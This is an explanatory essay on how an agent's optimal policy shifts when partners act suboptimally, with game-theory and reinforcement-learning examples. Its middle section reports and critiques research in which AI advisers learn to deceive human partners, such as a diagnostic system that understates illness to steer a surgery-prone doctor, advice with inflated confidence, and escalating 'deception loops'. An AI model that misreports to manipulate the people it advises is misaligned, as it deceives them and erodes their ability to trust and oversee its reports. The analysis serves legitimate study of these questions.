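# How an Agent's Optimal Policy Changes When Its Co-players Act Suboptimally

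## Best responses, mistakes and the three ways a policy can react

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how an agent (a person, a firm or a program that chooses actions) can find good actions by trying them and observing the rewards. Both fields bear on how an agent should act when it shares a task with someone who makes mistakes. The best response depends on the task. Sometimes the agent does best by counteracting the mistake, sometimes by going along with it, and sometimes by acting as though the other party were playing well, even if the mistake makes the result much worse.

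A co-player is any other decision-maker whose actions affect the agent's payoff, a number measuring how well the agent has done. A co-player with the same goal is a partner. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each situation. The best response is the policy that gives the agent the highest expected payoff, given what its co-players actually do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines the best response to σ as the π that maximises u(π, σ) with σ held fixed, where u(π, σ) is the agent's expected payoff when it follows policy π and the others follow σ. Several policies may tie for best, but the agent never needs to randomise, because an average of payoffs cannot exceed the largest of them.

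Players who share one payoff also have a joint optimum, the combination of policies that earns the team the most. Each player's policy in it is a best response to the others, since otherwise the team could earn more by changing that policy. An agent whose co-players follow the joint optimum therefore only has to play its own part. A co-player is suboptimal if its behaviour earns less, by a stated measure, than the best it could do. With such a co-player, the agent's part of the joint optimum may be a poor choice.

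*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) gives a small example. Agent A picks a column, its teammate B picks a row, and the team's payoff is the number in that cell.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| **B plays b1** | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| **B plays b2** | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The joint optimum is a2 with b2, worth 40, but Stone and colleagues write that an agent must adapt to its teammates "as they are, not as they should be". Suppose B always plays b0, perhaps because it does not know the payoffs well enough or does not trust A to do its part. Then a0, a1 and a2 yield 25, 10 and 0, so A's best response is a0 and its worst is a2.

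An erratic partner can have the same effect as a stubborn one. In a three-action team game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the best joint outcome is worth 10, but the action needed to reach it can lose the team 20 if the partner chooses wrongly. If the partner chooses at random, that action earns −3.33 on average, while a cautious action that can never earn more than 4 averages 1.33, so the cautious action is the best response.

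Wrongly assuming that the other player is perfect can do much more harm in a team than in a purely competitive game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares the two cases using two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the other tree, where the players share a payoff, the agent heads for a branch containing an 8, but its partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. In a purely competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent still gets at least the payoff it expected when the opponent makes mistakes, though it might get more by changing its policy to exploit them.

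### Offsetting, following and staying put

Three teams of two, each with a payoff short enough to work out by hand, show how differently the best response can react.

An adviser knows how severe a patient's illness is, a number T, and reports a number r to a doctor. The doctor habitually adds b to the reported figure and treats the patient for severity r + b. The team's loss is (r + b − T)², which penalizes both under-treatment and over-treatment, and penalizes large errors disproportionately. If b is zero, the best report is T. If T is 6 and b is 2, an honest report of 6 leads the doctor to treat for severity 8, and the team loses 4. If the adviser reports 4 instead, the doctor treats for severity 6 and the team loses nothing. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when r = T − b, so the adviser does best by subtracting exactly what the doctor adds, an adjustment called compensation, or offsetting.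 The example simplifies one in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024), in which the doctor overrates severity because they want to perform interesting surgeries.

The adviser can cancel the doctor's error completely only if the scale allows a low enough report and the doctor always adds exactly 2. If the scale starts at 0 and the true severity is 1, the adviser reports 0, the doctor treats for 2, and a loss of 1 remains. If the doctor's addition varies from case to case around an average of 2, the best report is still T − 2, which offsets the bias but not the noise, so the team's average loss equals the variance of the addition. Once the adviser reports 4 to compensate, adding 2 becomes the doctor's best response. If the doctor dropped the habit without telling the adviser, the team would lose 4 again.

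As an example of following, suppose an agent and its partner are neighbours who each build one half of a flood wall, to a height between 0 and 10. Water comes in over the lower half, and building higher takes the agent more effort, so the team's payoff is min(a, b) − 0.5a, where a is the agent's height and b is the partner's. (The formula leaves out the partner's effort to keep the sums short.) If both build to 10, the payoff is 5. If the partner stops at 6, the payoff is 6 − 5 = 1 when the agent still builds to 10, and 6 − 3 = 3 when it also stops at 6. Each unit the agent builds takes 0.5 off the payoff in effort, but adds 1 in protection only up to the partner's height. The agent's best height therefore falls from 10 to 6, and building higher to make up for the partner would only waste effort, even though it looks conscientious.

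Economists call this the weakest-link or minimum-effort game. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study a general version with any number of players, each of whom receives λ times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If λ is greater than 1, a player's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others. When λ is 2, the payoff is double that of the flood-wall game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses the same doubled payoff in a game for groups of language-model agents. Efforts in such a game are strategic complements, because an increase in one player's effort makes an increase in the others' worthwhile. The adviser's report and the doctor's addition are strategic substitutes, because an increase in one makes an increase in the other less worthwhile.

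The cost of effort matters as much as the bottleneck does. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes experiments in which students chose efforts from 1 to 7. Each student earned a fixed 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. A student who chose 7 when the lowest effort was 4 earned 70 cents, but would have earned a dollar by choosing 4. In groups of 14 to 16, 72 per cent of the students dropped to 1 within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent chose 7 by the fifth round. So when effort costs money, each player's best response to a low effort is to follow it, and a group in which everyone follows can end up at the lowest effort.

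The last team has a payoff of the form f(a) + g(b), with one term for each player. For example, two translators each take a chapter of a book, and the book's value is the sum of the chapters' values. The agent's chapter is worth 6a − a² after a hours of work, and the partner's is worth 4b − b² after b hours. The best choices are 3 hours for the agent and 2 for the partner, which give a total of 9 + 4 = 13. If the partner does nothing, the total drops to 9, but the agent should still work 3 hours, because working 2 or 4 would make its own chapter worth only 8. The difference in payoff between any two choices a and a′ is f(a) − f(a′), which doesn't depend on b, so the partner's mistakes can't change the agent's best choice. This separability is easily lost. If the agent can also spend hours on the partner's chapter, for instance, its choice affects both terms.

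The best response can also stay the same when the payoffs do interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can cooperate or defect, Garrido-Merchán's payoffs make defection better by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, so defection is best either way. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag earns 4 against 3 for the hare if the other player also hunts the stag, but 1 against 3 if the other hunts a hare, so the best action switches. The best action changes only if the interaction is large enough to overturn the agent's margin, the amount by which its usual best action beats the alternative.

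### Finding a best response by trial and error

The calculations above assume that the agent knows its partner's habits. A learning agent starts without that knowledge, and the simplest model of its problem is the bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines. In the basic model described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), each machine pays a random reward from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the gambler sees only the reward of the machine just played. The gambler must balance exploration (trying machines to learn what they pay) against exploitation (playing the one that looks best so far). The adviser's task fits this model if the patients arrive as unrelated cases. Suppose the adviser can report the truth, or the truth minus 1, 2 or 3. If the doctor adds 2, the losses are 4, 1, 0 and 1. An adviser that tries all four options and keeps the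 best will settle on subtracting 2, even if it doesn't know that the doctor exists or exaggerates.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, extends the bandit problem by letting the agent's current choice affect the choices available later. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent wants the largest total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted, so it may accept a poor reward now to reach a better state. One standard method, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward for each pair of state and action, and corrects the estimates with experience. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites Watkins and Dayan's classic 1992 proof that these estimates converge to the true optimal values provided the agent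 visits every such pair infinitely often.

If a partner follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state, the agent can treat the partner as part of the environment. For each state and each action of the agent, the next-state probabilities and rewards are averaged over the partner's possible actions, weighted by how likely the partner is to take each one. Garrido-Merchán states as a proposition that the agent then faces an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is exactly a best response to the partner. This holds even if the partner plays badly, so the same learning method that finds the agent's part of the joint optimum with a perfect partner will find the best response to a clumsy one.

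*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses this construction by freezing the other players, treating their behaviour as part of the environment, and solving the single-agent problem that remains. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*, fitted a model to their moves, and trained an agent with that model as its partner.

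Stability here means that the partner's rule stays the same, though the rule can involve chance or memory. If the partner reacts to earlier rounds, the agent can treat the partner's memory as part of the state, although the problem is harder when the agent cannot observe that memory. The construction fails when the partner is also learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best response to a player who always plays rock, but once that player starts to adjust, the best response changes with every adjustment. The agent's past experience then reflects a rule the partner no longer follows, and the convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not apply.

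### Where the views part

Few people would dispute the arithmetic, but they disagree about which of these situations a real agent is in, starting with whether the payoffs interact. Swaminathan and Danks hold that learning agents will inevitably compensate for human shortcomings. That fits the adviser and doctor examples, but not the flood wall, where the best response is to do less, or the translators, where there is nothing to adjust.

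The best policy also depends on whether the partner is fixed. In the matrix above, A can earn at most 25 per round with a teammate who never leaves b0. But Stone and colleagues also consider a teammate who always plays the best response to A's previous action. A can then play a2 and get 0 for one round, after which B plays b2 and A gets 40 every round. After three rounds A has a total of 80, compared with 75 from three rounds at 25. People who think an agent should improve its partner usually have this kind of partner in mind. Others may also change without the agent intending it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the people and institutions around it observe its behaviour and adapt, so the environment it learned from is no longer the one it acts in.

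An adviser who sees unrelated patients can treat each report as a separate decision. In a longer task, the agent's action also determines the situation in which the partner acts next, so it can affect how often the partner has a chance to make a mistake and how much harm each mistake does.

An agent can also do worse if it is wrong about its co-player's mistake. An adviser who subtracts 2 for a doctor who in fact adds nothing causes a loss of 4, the same loss as when an honest adviser is paired with the exaggerating doctor. An agent can also wrongly assume that its co-player makes no mistake. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in their kitchen game when the best plan is for the human to fetch an onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the human is visibly going for a plate. An agent that assumes optimal play expects the human to turn round, so it keeps heading for a plate of its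 own and the two fail to coordinate.

Finally, whether a partner's behaviour counts as a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a version of the same game in which tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup. A person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes is suboptimal by the game's score. An agent that has practised only with efficient onion cooks spoils that person's soup. The paper proposes training such agents with partners of varied tastes, including tastes that lower the score.

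## The argument that a learning agent will inevitably compensate

People who use the same AI system often have different values, and one response is to let the system adapt to each user. Swaminathan and Danks see a problem with this when someone other than the user sets the standard of success. A hospital, for example, may judge a doctor and a diagnostic system together by how well the patients do, whatever the doctor wants. A system that learns from that standard may adapt to the doctor by working around the doctor's failings, sometimes deceptively. Swaminathan and Danks call it social compensation when an AI bases its decisions on its human partner's deficiencies relative to the team's objectives. In their abstract they write only that an adaptive system "may develop" such strategies, but in the paper they argue that a learning system inevitably will.

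In the main example, the team's goal, G, is the patient's health. The doctor's goal, H, is different because the doctor enjoys interesting surgery and so tends to treat patients as sicker than they are. The diagnostic system can only tell the doctor how ill each patient is. Suppose it learns by reinforcement, from a reward R_G that depends on how the patients fare. When it reports accurately, some patients have operations they don't need. When it reports a milder illness, the doctor holds back, the patient does better and the reward goes up. Over time, the system learns to routinely understate illness to this doctor, though it would report accurately to a colleague with no special taste for surgery.

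The example is strong because it requires little. A reward that depends on the result, some freedom in what to report, and enough patients are sufficient for the system to learn to deceive. Nobody programs it to do so, and it doesn't need to know what surgery is or why the doctor likes it.

### The proof

Swaminathan and Danks back up the example with a short proof, in which they compare the agent's best policy when the human acts optimally for G with its best policy when the human doesn't. The state includes everything that affects the reward except the agent's own action, so it includes what the human does. Let s be a state in which the human acts optimally, s′ the same state except that the human errs, and R_G(s, a) the expected reward when the agent takes action a in state s.

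1. Beside an optimal human, the best policy π* chooses the action a* that maximises R_G(s, a).
2. When the human errs, that action earns less than before: R_G(s′, a*) < R_G(s, a*).
3. Some other action a′ now earns more than a* does: R_G(s′, a′) > R_G(s′, a*).
4. The policy π′ that is optimal beside the erring human therefore does not choose a*, so π′ ≠ π*.

In the hospital example, honest reporting is best if the doctor operates only when necessary. With the surgery-loving doctor, honest reports lead to needless operations and a lower reward than understated ones would. Since a reinforcement learner moves towards whatever earns the most reward, Swaminathan and Danks conclude that it will learn to compensate.

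A footnote adds the assumption that the agent's earlier actions don't affect which cases it meets later. This rules out a patient who comes back sicker because an understated report delayed a necessary operation, and a hospital that sends the doctor different patients once the number of operations falls. Because the state includes what the human does, it also rules out a doctor who becomes suspicious after a run of mild reports and starts disregarding them. Swaminathan and Danks later describe loops in which the system and its user escalate against each other, and the assumption fails there.

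### What the premises contribute

The proof is valid but circular. Its premise that another action now earns more than a* is equivalent to its conclusion that the best policy has changed. It gives no reason to expect that human mistakes will generally make another action better.

The examples of the adviser, the flood wall and the translators show that the premise that the mistake lowers the reward doesn't supply that reason, even though a loss suggests that there is something to win back.

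| Team | Payoff with no mistake | Payoff after the partner's mistake, if the agent does not change | Best payoff the agent can then get | Agent's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser and doctor | 0 | −4 | 0 | Reports 4 instead of 6 |
| Neighbours with a flood wall | 5 | 1 | 3 | Builds to 6 instead of 10 |
| Translators | 13 | 9 | 9 | Still works 3 hours |

Each team loses exactly 4 because of the partner's mistake. The adviser can recover all of the loss by counteracting the mistake, and the neighbour can recover half of it by doing less. The translator can recover none of it, because the values of the two chapters are added together.

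The premise about lost reward is also redundant. Suppose the team starts from its joint optimum and the human's mistake doesn't reduce the team's reward as long as the agent keeps to a*. The team then still earns the most that any combination of actions can earn, so no other action can beat a*. Therefore, if another action does beat a*, the mistake must have reduced the reward the team gets with a*.

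The flood wall example is different because the agent's policy changes but does not offset the mistake. Whether that counts as compensation depends on the definition. Swaminathan and Danks's definition includes any decision that depends on the partner's deficiencies, so it covers building a lower wall because the neighbour did. But their surgery example, and the related worry about deception, involve a system that pushes against what the human is doing. A system that booked operating theatres for the same doctor might instead do best by booking more of them. The translators are a counterexample under either meaning of compensation.

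Economists have had a similar dispute. In 1956 Lipsey and Lancaster argued that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, it should in general depart from the others as well. Hammond (2000), in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*, points out that this holds under particular assumptions about the distortion. Diamond and Mirrlees showed in 1971 that when a government has to rely on commodity taxes, which distort what people buy, the best policy can still keep production fully efficient. Their theorem also has conditions, some of which Hammond relaxes. In an economy, as in a team, whether one flaw justifies a departure elsewhere depends on how the parts connect.

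### From the best policy to what an agent learns

The proof identifies the best policy, but it doesn't show what a learning system will end up doing, which is what the claim of inevitability is about. *Bias Mitigation via Compensation in Multi-agent Systems* (Swaminathan, 2024), a master's thesis that Danks supervised, works through a small example of the learning. In this example the clinician always prescribes too weak a treatment, which is the opposite of the surgeon's error. The system can exaggerate the patient's symptoms, understate them or leave the record alone. Exaggerating gets the patient the right treatment and earns a reward of 2, understating earns −1, and leaving the record alone earns 0.

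The system exaggerates with probability p and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two actions. Its expected reward is 2p − (1 − p)/2, or 2.5p − 0.5, which rises with p. The system learns by policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts its policy to raise expected reward. This drives p towards 1, so the system learns to exaggerate almost every time.

As in the proof, the result depends on an assumption, this time in the table of rewards. Swaminathan explains that the reward for success exceeds the penalty for failure so that the algorithm keeps trying rather than settling on leaving the record alone. The restriction on the policy also matters. Suppose exaggerating earned −0.25. Leaving the record alone would then be the best action, but the expected reward would be −0.25p − 0.5(1 − p), or 0.25p − 0.5, which still rises with p. The system would still learn to exaggerate,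 because it has no other way to understate less often. A system can therefore learn to distort its reports even when honesty would earn more, so its learning to distort them doesn't prove that distortion was optimal.

Besides simulations and a signalling game, Swaminathan supports the claim of inevitability with cases in which systems learned to deceive without being told to. Researchers at Meta trained a negotiating system that learned to feign interest in items it did not value so that it could later concede them. But that system was bargaining for its own advantage, not correcting a teammate's mistake. In another case, Floreano and colleagues evolved colonies of robots that could signal to one another. Cooperative signals evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar, meaning that they had similar control settings. When the robots were dissimilar and selection acted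 mainly on individual performance, they evolved false signals about the location of food. This case counts against inevitability, because much the same adaptive process produced honest or deceptive signals depending on what it selected for.

### When the doctor reacts to the report

The proof includes the human's behaviour in the state, so it treats that behaviour as settled before the agent acts. Swaminathan's example does the same, since its states are that the doctor's treatment will be too aggressive, correct or too conservative. But if the treatment were fixed in advance, no report could improve it. The surgery example works only because the doctor reads the report before deciding on the treatment.

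Let the response function h(r) be the severity the doctor treats for after reading a report of r, and let T be the true severity, so that the team's reward is −(h(r) − T)². An honest report leads the doctor to treat for h(T). The best policy changes if and only if some report the system can make would bring the treatment closer to T than h(T) is.

If the doctor adds 2 to every report, so that h(r) = r + 2, the system should subtract 2. If the doctor ignores the reports and treats everyone for a severity of 8, a patient whose true severity is 6 still gets the wrong treatment, but every report earns the same reward, so the system gains nothing by misreporting. When the doctor makes a yes-or-no decision, misreporting may help only some patients. Suppose patients need surgery from severity 5 upwards, but the doctor operates from 3 upwards. Reporting a severity below 3 spares a patient at 4 unnecessary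 surgery. Misreporting doesn't help patients at 2 or 6, because an honest report already leads to the right decision.

Part of the original claim holds when stated more precisely. Suppose a higher report never leads the doctor to treat for a lower severity, and an honest report leads to overtreatment. Then any report that improves the result must reduce treatment, and only a lower report can do that. So if the system can do better than reporting honestly, it does so by understating the severity. In tasks of this kind, any change in the best policy offsets the co-player's error.

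The right adjustment may still differ from patient to patient. Suppose the doctor averages the system's report with a habitual guess of 8. For a patient at severity 6, the best report is 4, because the average of 4 and 8 is 6. For a patient at severity 9, the best report is 10. Given accurate reports, the doctor would overtreat the first patient and undertreat the second, so the system should understate the first illness and overstate the second. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) analyses a richer version, in which the recipient of the advice has prior beliefs and may also consult a personal AI. The adviser's best recommendation starts from the decision the adviser wants, corrects for the recipient's prior beliefs, and counteracts whatever the personal AI is likely to recommend.

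*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) estimates a response function from real behaviour. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from, and marked their confidence on a sliding scale. They then saw advice and could revise their responses. The researchers had built the advice from earlier participants' answers, as a stand-in for an AI system. People changed their responses between 35 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The researchers fitted one model of whether a person would respond to advice and another of how far they would move, then used both to find which stated confidence for the advice would lead to the best final answers.

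The best adjustment overstated the advice's confidence without changing the recommended answer. When Vodrahalli and colleagues tried this on new participants, accuracy and confidence in the correct answer rose on nearly all of the four tasks. In a follow-up with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with unmodified advice. These participants had been underusing advice that was usually right, and the exaggeration partly made up for that. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

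They also assumed that each person's way of responding stayed the same throughout, and gave participants no feedback on individual questions. *Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that this assumption would not hold for long if people could see the results. Its participants judged whether an AI system's answers were correct, given the system's stated confidence, and learned immediately whether they had judged correctly. They steadily improved whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher stated confidence meant lower accuracy. A person who learns this way changes h, and may undo the adjustment the agent has learned to make.

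*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models an AI system that slants its messages towards what the user already favours. A user who knows the average slant subtracts it, so on average the slant has no effect on the user's choices. Only a slant greater than the user expects moves the decision in that direction.

With the surgery-loving doctor, this compensation escalates. Suppose the doctor wants to treat every patient as if their severity were 2 points higher than it is. If the doctor trusts the reports, the system does best by subtracting 2. Once the doctor expects that and adds it back, the system must subtract 4, and then 6. On a scale that starts at 0, the system eventually reports 0 for everyone and the doctor learns nothing. Swaminathan describes a similar "Deception Loop", which cannot continue because greater deception is easier to detect. A user who discovers the deception may then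 ignore the system altogether. At that point h is flat, so no report earns the system more than any other.

### How well the claim holds in real tasks

Swaminathan and Danks could best reply that payoffs like the translators' are rare where people and AI systems work together. Each translator has a chapter of their own, whereas everything achieved by a system that only gives advice depends on how the person responds. If the person errs but still pays attention to the advice, there will often be some report that improves the decision.

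*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) provides some evidence that the best AI system depends on the human it works with. Its adaptive combination of specialised models raised the accuracy of human-AI teams by up to 9 per cent compared with a standard model trained for its own accuracy, even though each specialised model was less accurate alone. If the human's behaviour made no difference to which system was best, the system that was most accurate alone would also have made the best teammate. The result doesn't show that a system should always offset human errors. The combined system sometimes complements people's judgement and sometimes aligns with it. Aligning can build trust, but according to the paper it can also reinforce poor decisions.

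Designers could try to avoid compensation by replacing R_G with R_H, which rewards the system for what the human wants. The system would then have no reason to work against the doctor's love of surgery. Swaminathan and Danks reply that a system's knowledge of a person's own goal is always partial and noisy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives this reply a mathematical basis. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, and different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour. A doctor who often operates may enjoy surgery, overestimate its benefits or fear missing a serious illness. The method also needs a model of how people turn goals into actions, and simple models leave out much of human psychology. Skalse and Abate conclude that nobody can realistically eliminate either problem,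 except perhaps in very narrow domains.

If the system's estimate of H is wrong, the estimate plays the role that G did before. A doctor who pursues H perfectly will look suboptimal by that estimate, and the system may learn to work around choices that were not mistakes. This reply shows that some gap between the system's reward and the human's goal is likely to remain. It doesn't show that another action will earn more because of the gap, so the proof still has the same weak point. The reply also matters less in the hospital, which has good reason to keep patients' health as the standard even if it could learn the doctor's wishes exactly.

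The hospital could instead keep R_G and add a penalty for inaccurate reports. Suppose the doctor adds 2 and the system understates the illness by k, with a penalty of c per unit. The total loss is (2 − k)² + ck. Without a penalty, the best k is 2. With a penalty of 1 per unit, it falls to 1.5. With a penalty of 4 or more, it is zero, so the system reports honestly and the doctor overtreats. To enforce the penalty, the hospital would need a way to check reports against the patients' true condition.

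## The view that payoffs decide whether and in which direction the policy shifts

Economists who study how one person's mistakes affect a group usually begin with the payoffs. In their view, a co-player's mistake affects the agent's choice only if it changes the differences in value between the agent's options. If the mistake lowers the value of every option equally, the agent should keep its policy, however large the loss. If it lowers the value of some options more than others, the agent may need to switch, and the payoffs also determine whether the switch counteracts the mistake or goes along with it.

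### When a mistake changes the best action

The simplest case is a one-shot game, in which each player acts once without seeing what the other does. Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when it chooses a and the co-player chooses b. Suppose the co-player should choose b* but chooses b′ instead, and let a* be the agent's best response to b*. For any alternative action a, define two numbers:

m = u(a*, b*) − u(a, b*)

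I = m − [u(a*, b′) − u(a, b′)]

The margin, m, is the lead that a* has over an alternative when the co-player makes no mistake. The interaction, I, is how much the mistake shrinks that lead. After the mistake the lead is m − I, so the alternative beats a* exactly when I is greater than m, and the best response changes if any alternative does. The derivation assumes that the co-player's action stays the same whatever the agent does. It doesn't require smooth payoffs or a shared goal, and it holds whatever the reason for the co-player's mistake.

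Often the agent has to choose before it knows whether the co-player will err. If the co-player chooses b′ with probability e and b* otherwise, the expected lead of a* over the alternative is (1 − e)m + e(m − I) = m − eI. When I is positive, the alternative is better once e exceeds m/I. If I is no greater than m, that threshold is at least 1, so a* remains optimal even if the co-player always errs.

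For example, suppose an agent and a partner run a café. The partner has to light the oven at dawn, and the agent, working at home, prepares either pies, which need the oven, or salads, which don't. The payoffs are the café's takings.

| | Partner lights the oven | Partner forgets |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes pies** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent makes salads** | 7 | 6 |

Pies lead salads by 3 when the partner remembers the oven, and salads lead by 6 when the partner forgets. The interaction is therefore 9, and the threshold for switching to salads is 3/9, or one in three. If the partner forgets a quarter of the time, pies average 7.5 and salads 6.75. If the partner forgets half the time, pies average 5 and salads 6.5. An agent that could check the oven before cooking would make salads only on the days the partner forgot, and would average 9 with the partner who forgets a quarter of the time.

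The condition does not depend on the size of the loss. If the partner lights the oven but dents the delivery van, which costs 8 whether the agent makes pies or salads, pies earn 2 and salads −1. Pies still lead by 3, so the agent should keep making them. If instead the partner lights the oven late, so that pies earn 6 and salads still earn 7, the mistake costs only 4 but the agent should switch. A mistake can also affect the two options unequally without changing the choice. If the partner opens at noon and sells half of everything, pies earn 5 and salads 3.5, so pies still lead by 1.5.

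With more than two actions, a* stops being best at the lowest of the thresholds. In the matrix that Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein use, suppose the teammate plays b2 but slips to b0 with probability e. Action a0 overtakes a2 once e passes 40/65, or about 0.62, while a1 overtakes a2 only once e passes 0.75. Because the payoff of 40 for a2 against b2 is so large, a2 can remain the best choice even if the teammate errs more than half the time.

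When a co-player can err in several ways, the agent multiplies each interaction by the probability of that mistake and compares the sum with the margin. Some mistakes increase the lead of a*, so their interactions are negative and can cancel the others. In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, Fehr and Tyran (2005) discuss a similar hope among economists that people's departures from rationality are random and more or less cancel out across a market. They answer that the biases in the research literature are systematic. An agent can't count on cancellation if its partner errs systematically, for example by always overestimating.

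### Games in which the best action stays put

The translators' payoff, f(a) + g(b), has zero interaction for every pair of actions and every possible mistake, and only payoffs with this additive form do. With any other payoff, some mistake by the co-player changes how much better one of the agent's actions is than another, though the change may never be large enough to alter which action is best.

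A dominant action is one that does at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do. Co-players may greatly affect its payoff, but they can never make another action better. The standard example is bidding one's true value in a second-price auction, where bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the agent, and let p be the highest bid among its rivals. If the agent bids 100, it wins whenever p is below 100 and makes a profit of 100 − p. Bidding 120 instead changes the result only if p is between 100 and 120, and then the agent pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 80 changes the result only if p is between 80 and 100, and then the agent misses out on a profit. If the highest-bidding rival carelessly bids 95 instead of 60, the agent's profit falls from 40 to 5, but it still can't do better than bidding 100.

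That conclusion holds only if the agent knows what the item is worth to it and cares only about its profit from this one sale. It fails for an oil field whose contents nobody knows, because winning is evidence that the rivals' estimates were lower, and the right bid depends on how the rivals turn estimates into bids. It also fails if the winner pays their own bid. An agent that knows its rival will bid 60 should then bid just above 60, and if the rival carelessly bids 95, the agent should bid just above 95. The bidders, the item and the mistake are the same in both auctions, so the difference in pricing rule determines whether the agent should react.

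An action that isn't dominant can remain optimal when a co-player makes a particular mistake, as the pies do when the café opens late. The agent may also be unable to adjust. A nurse who already works the longest shift the hospital allows can't cover for an absent colleague, even though more cover would help. Longer tasks, such as giving advice over many steps, have other cases in which the optimal policy doesn't shift.

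### Which way the policy moves

A shift in policy has a direction only when the actions lie on a scale, such as hours worked or units produced, so switching from pies to salads is neither a move up nor a move down. When the actions do lie on a scale and the payoff is smooth, calculus gives both the direction and the size of the shift.

Write u_a for the marginal payoff, the rate at which the payoff changes as the agent does slightly more. At a best response a*(b) that is not at the end of the scale, the marginal payoff is zero, since otherwise a little more or a little less would be better:

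u_a(a*(b), b) = 0

Let the co-player's action b change slightly. The marginal payoff changes directly, at a rate u_ab, and also because the agent adjusts, at a rate u_aa for each unit of adjustment. The two effects have to sum to zero for the agent's choice to remain optimal:

u_aa × (da*/db) + u_ab = 0, so da*/db = −u_ab / u_aa

The formula requires the payoff to be twice differentiable and u_aa to be negative, meaning that each extra unit of the agent's action is worth less than the one before. The slope then has the same sign as u_ab, so the actions are strategic substitutes when u_ab is negative and strategic complements when it is positive.

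Suppose an agent and its partner pump a and b units of water into a tank that should hold 10. The agent's payoff is −(a + b − 10)² − ca², where the first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises the agent's own pumping. Setting the marginal payoff to zero gives a best response of (10 − b)/(1 + c). Here u_ab is −2 and u_aa is −2(1 + c), so the slope is −1/(1 + c). When c is 0, the agent replaces every unit the partner fails to supply. When c is 1, it replaces half, and when c is 9, it replaces a tenth.

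If c = 1 and the partner pumps its maximum of 5, the agent pumps 2.5 and the payoff is −12.5. If the partner slips to 3, the agent's best response rises to 3.5, which replaces half of the missing water. Without this adjustment, the payoff would fall by 14, to −26.5. With it, the payoff is −24.5, so the agent recovers only one seventh of the loss, because the extra pumping is itself costly and the tank is still well short of its target.

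In the café, a small enough mistake did not change the menu, but with the tank, any slip changes the agent's best response. If the agent pumps d more than its usual 2.5, it gives up a margin of 2d² when the partner performs well, while the partner's slip creates an interaction of 4d. As d gets smaller, the margin shrinks faster than the interaction, so some small increase is always better than none. Here, any increase below 2 is better than none, and an increase of 1 is best. If the pump had settings only for 0, 2.5 and 5, the next setting up would have a margin of 12.5 and an interaction of only 10, so the agent should stay at 2.5.

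The flood-wall payoff has a kink where the two heights meet, so the formula doesn't apply there, but comparing whole units works instead. If an extra unit from the agent is worth more when its partner does more, then its partner doing less never gives it a reason to do more.

The sign of the slope depends on how one measures the actions. The adviser's report and the doctor's addition are substitutes. But if one instead measures how far the adviser understates the illness, that number rises with the doctor's addition, so the same behaviour counts as complementary under the formula. A negative slope means offsetting only if both actions, as measured, push the result the same way.

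The direction can also change with the size of the mistake. Suppose a footbridge raises the agent's payoff by 6.5 once the agent and a partner have put in 10 days of work between them, and by nothing before then. Each day the agent works lowers its payoff by 1. If the partner works 5 days, the agent should work the other 5, for a net payoff of 1.5. If the partner works 4, the agent should work 6 and still gain 0.5. If the partner works only 3, the agent would have to work 7 days to finish the bridge and would lose more than it gained, so it should do nothing.

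### Rival firms and naive crowds

The terms "strategic substitutes" and "strategic complements" come from the study of competition between firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (a 1983 working paper, published in a journal in 1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer examined how a firm's move in one market changes what its competitors do in another. They found that the effect depends on whether more aggressive play by one firm, meaning a lower price or a higher output, raises or lowers the others' marginal profit. They contrast this with earlier work on total profits. A rival's aggression normally reduces a firm's total profit, but that doesn't determine whether the firm should respond by expanding or retreating.

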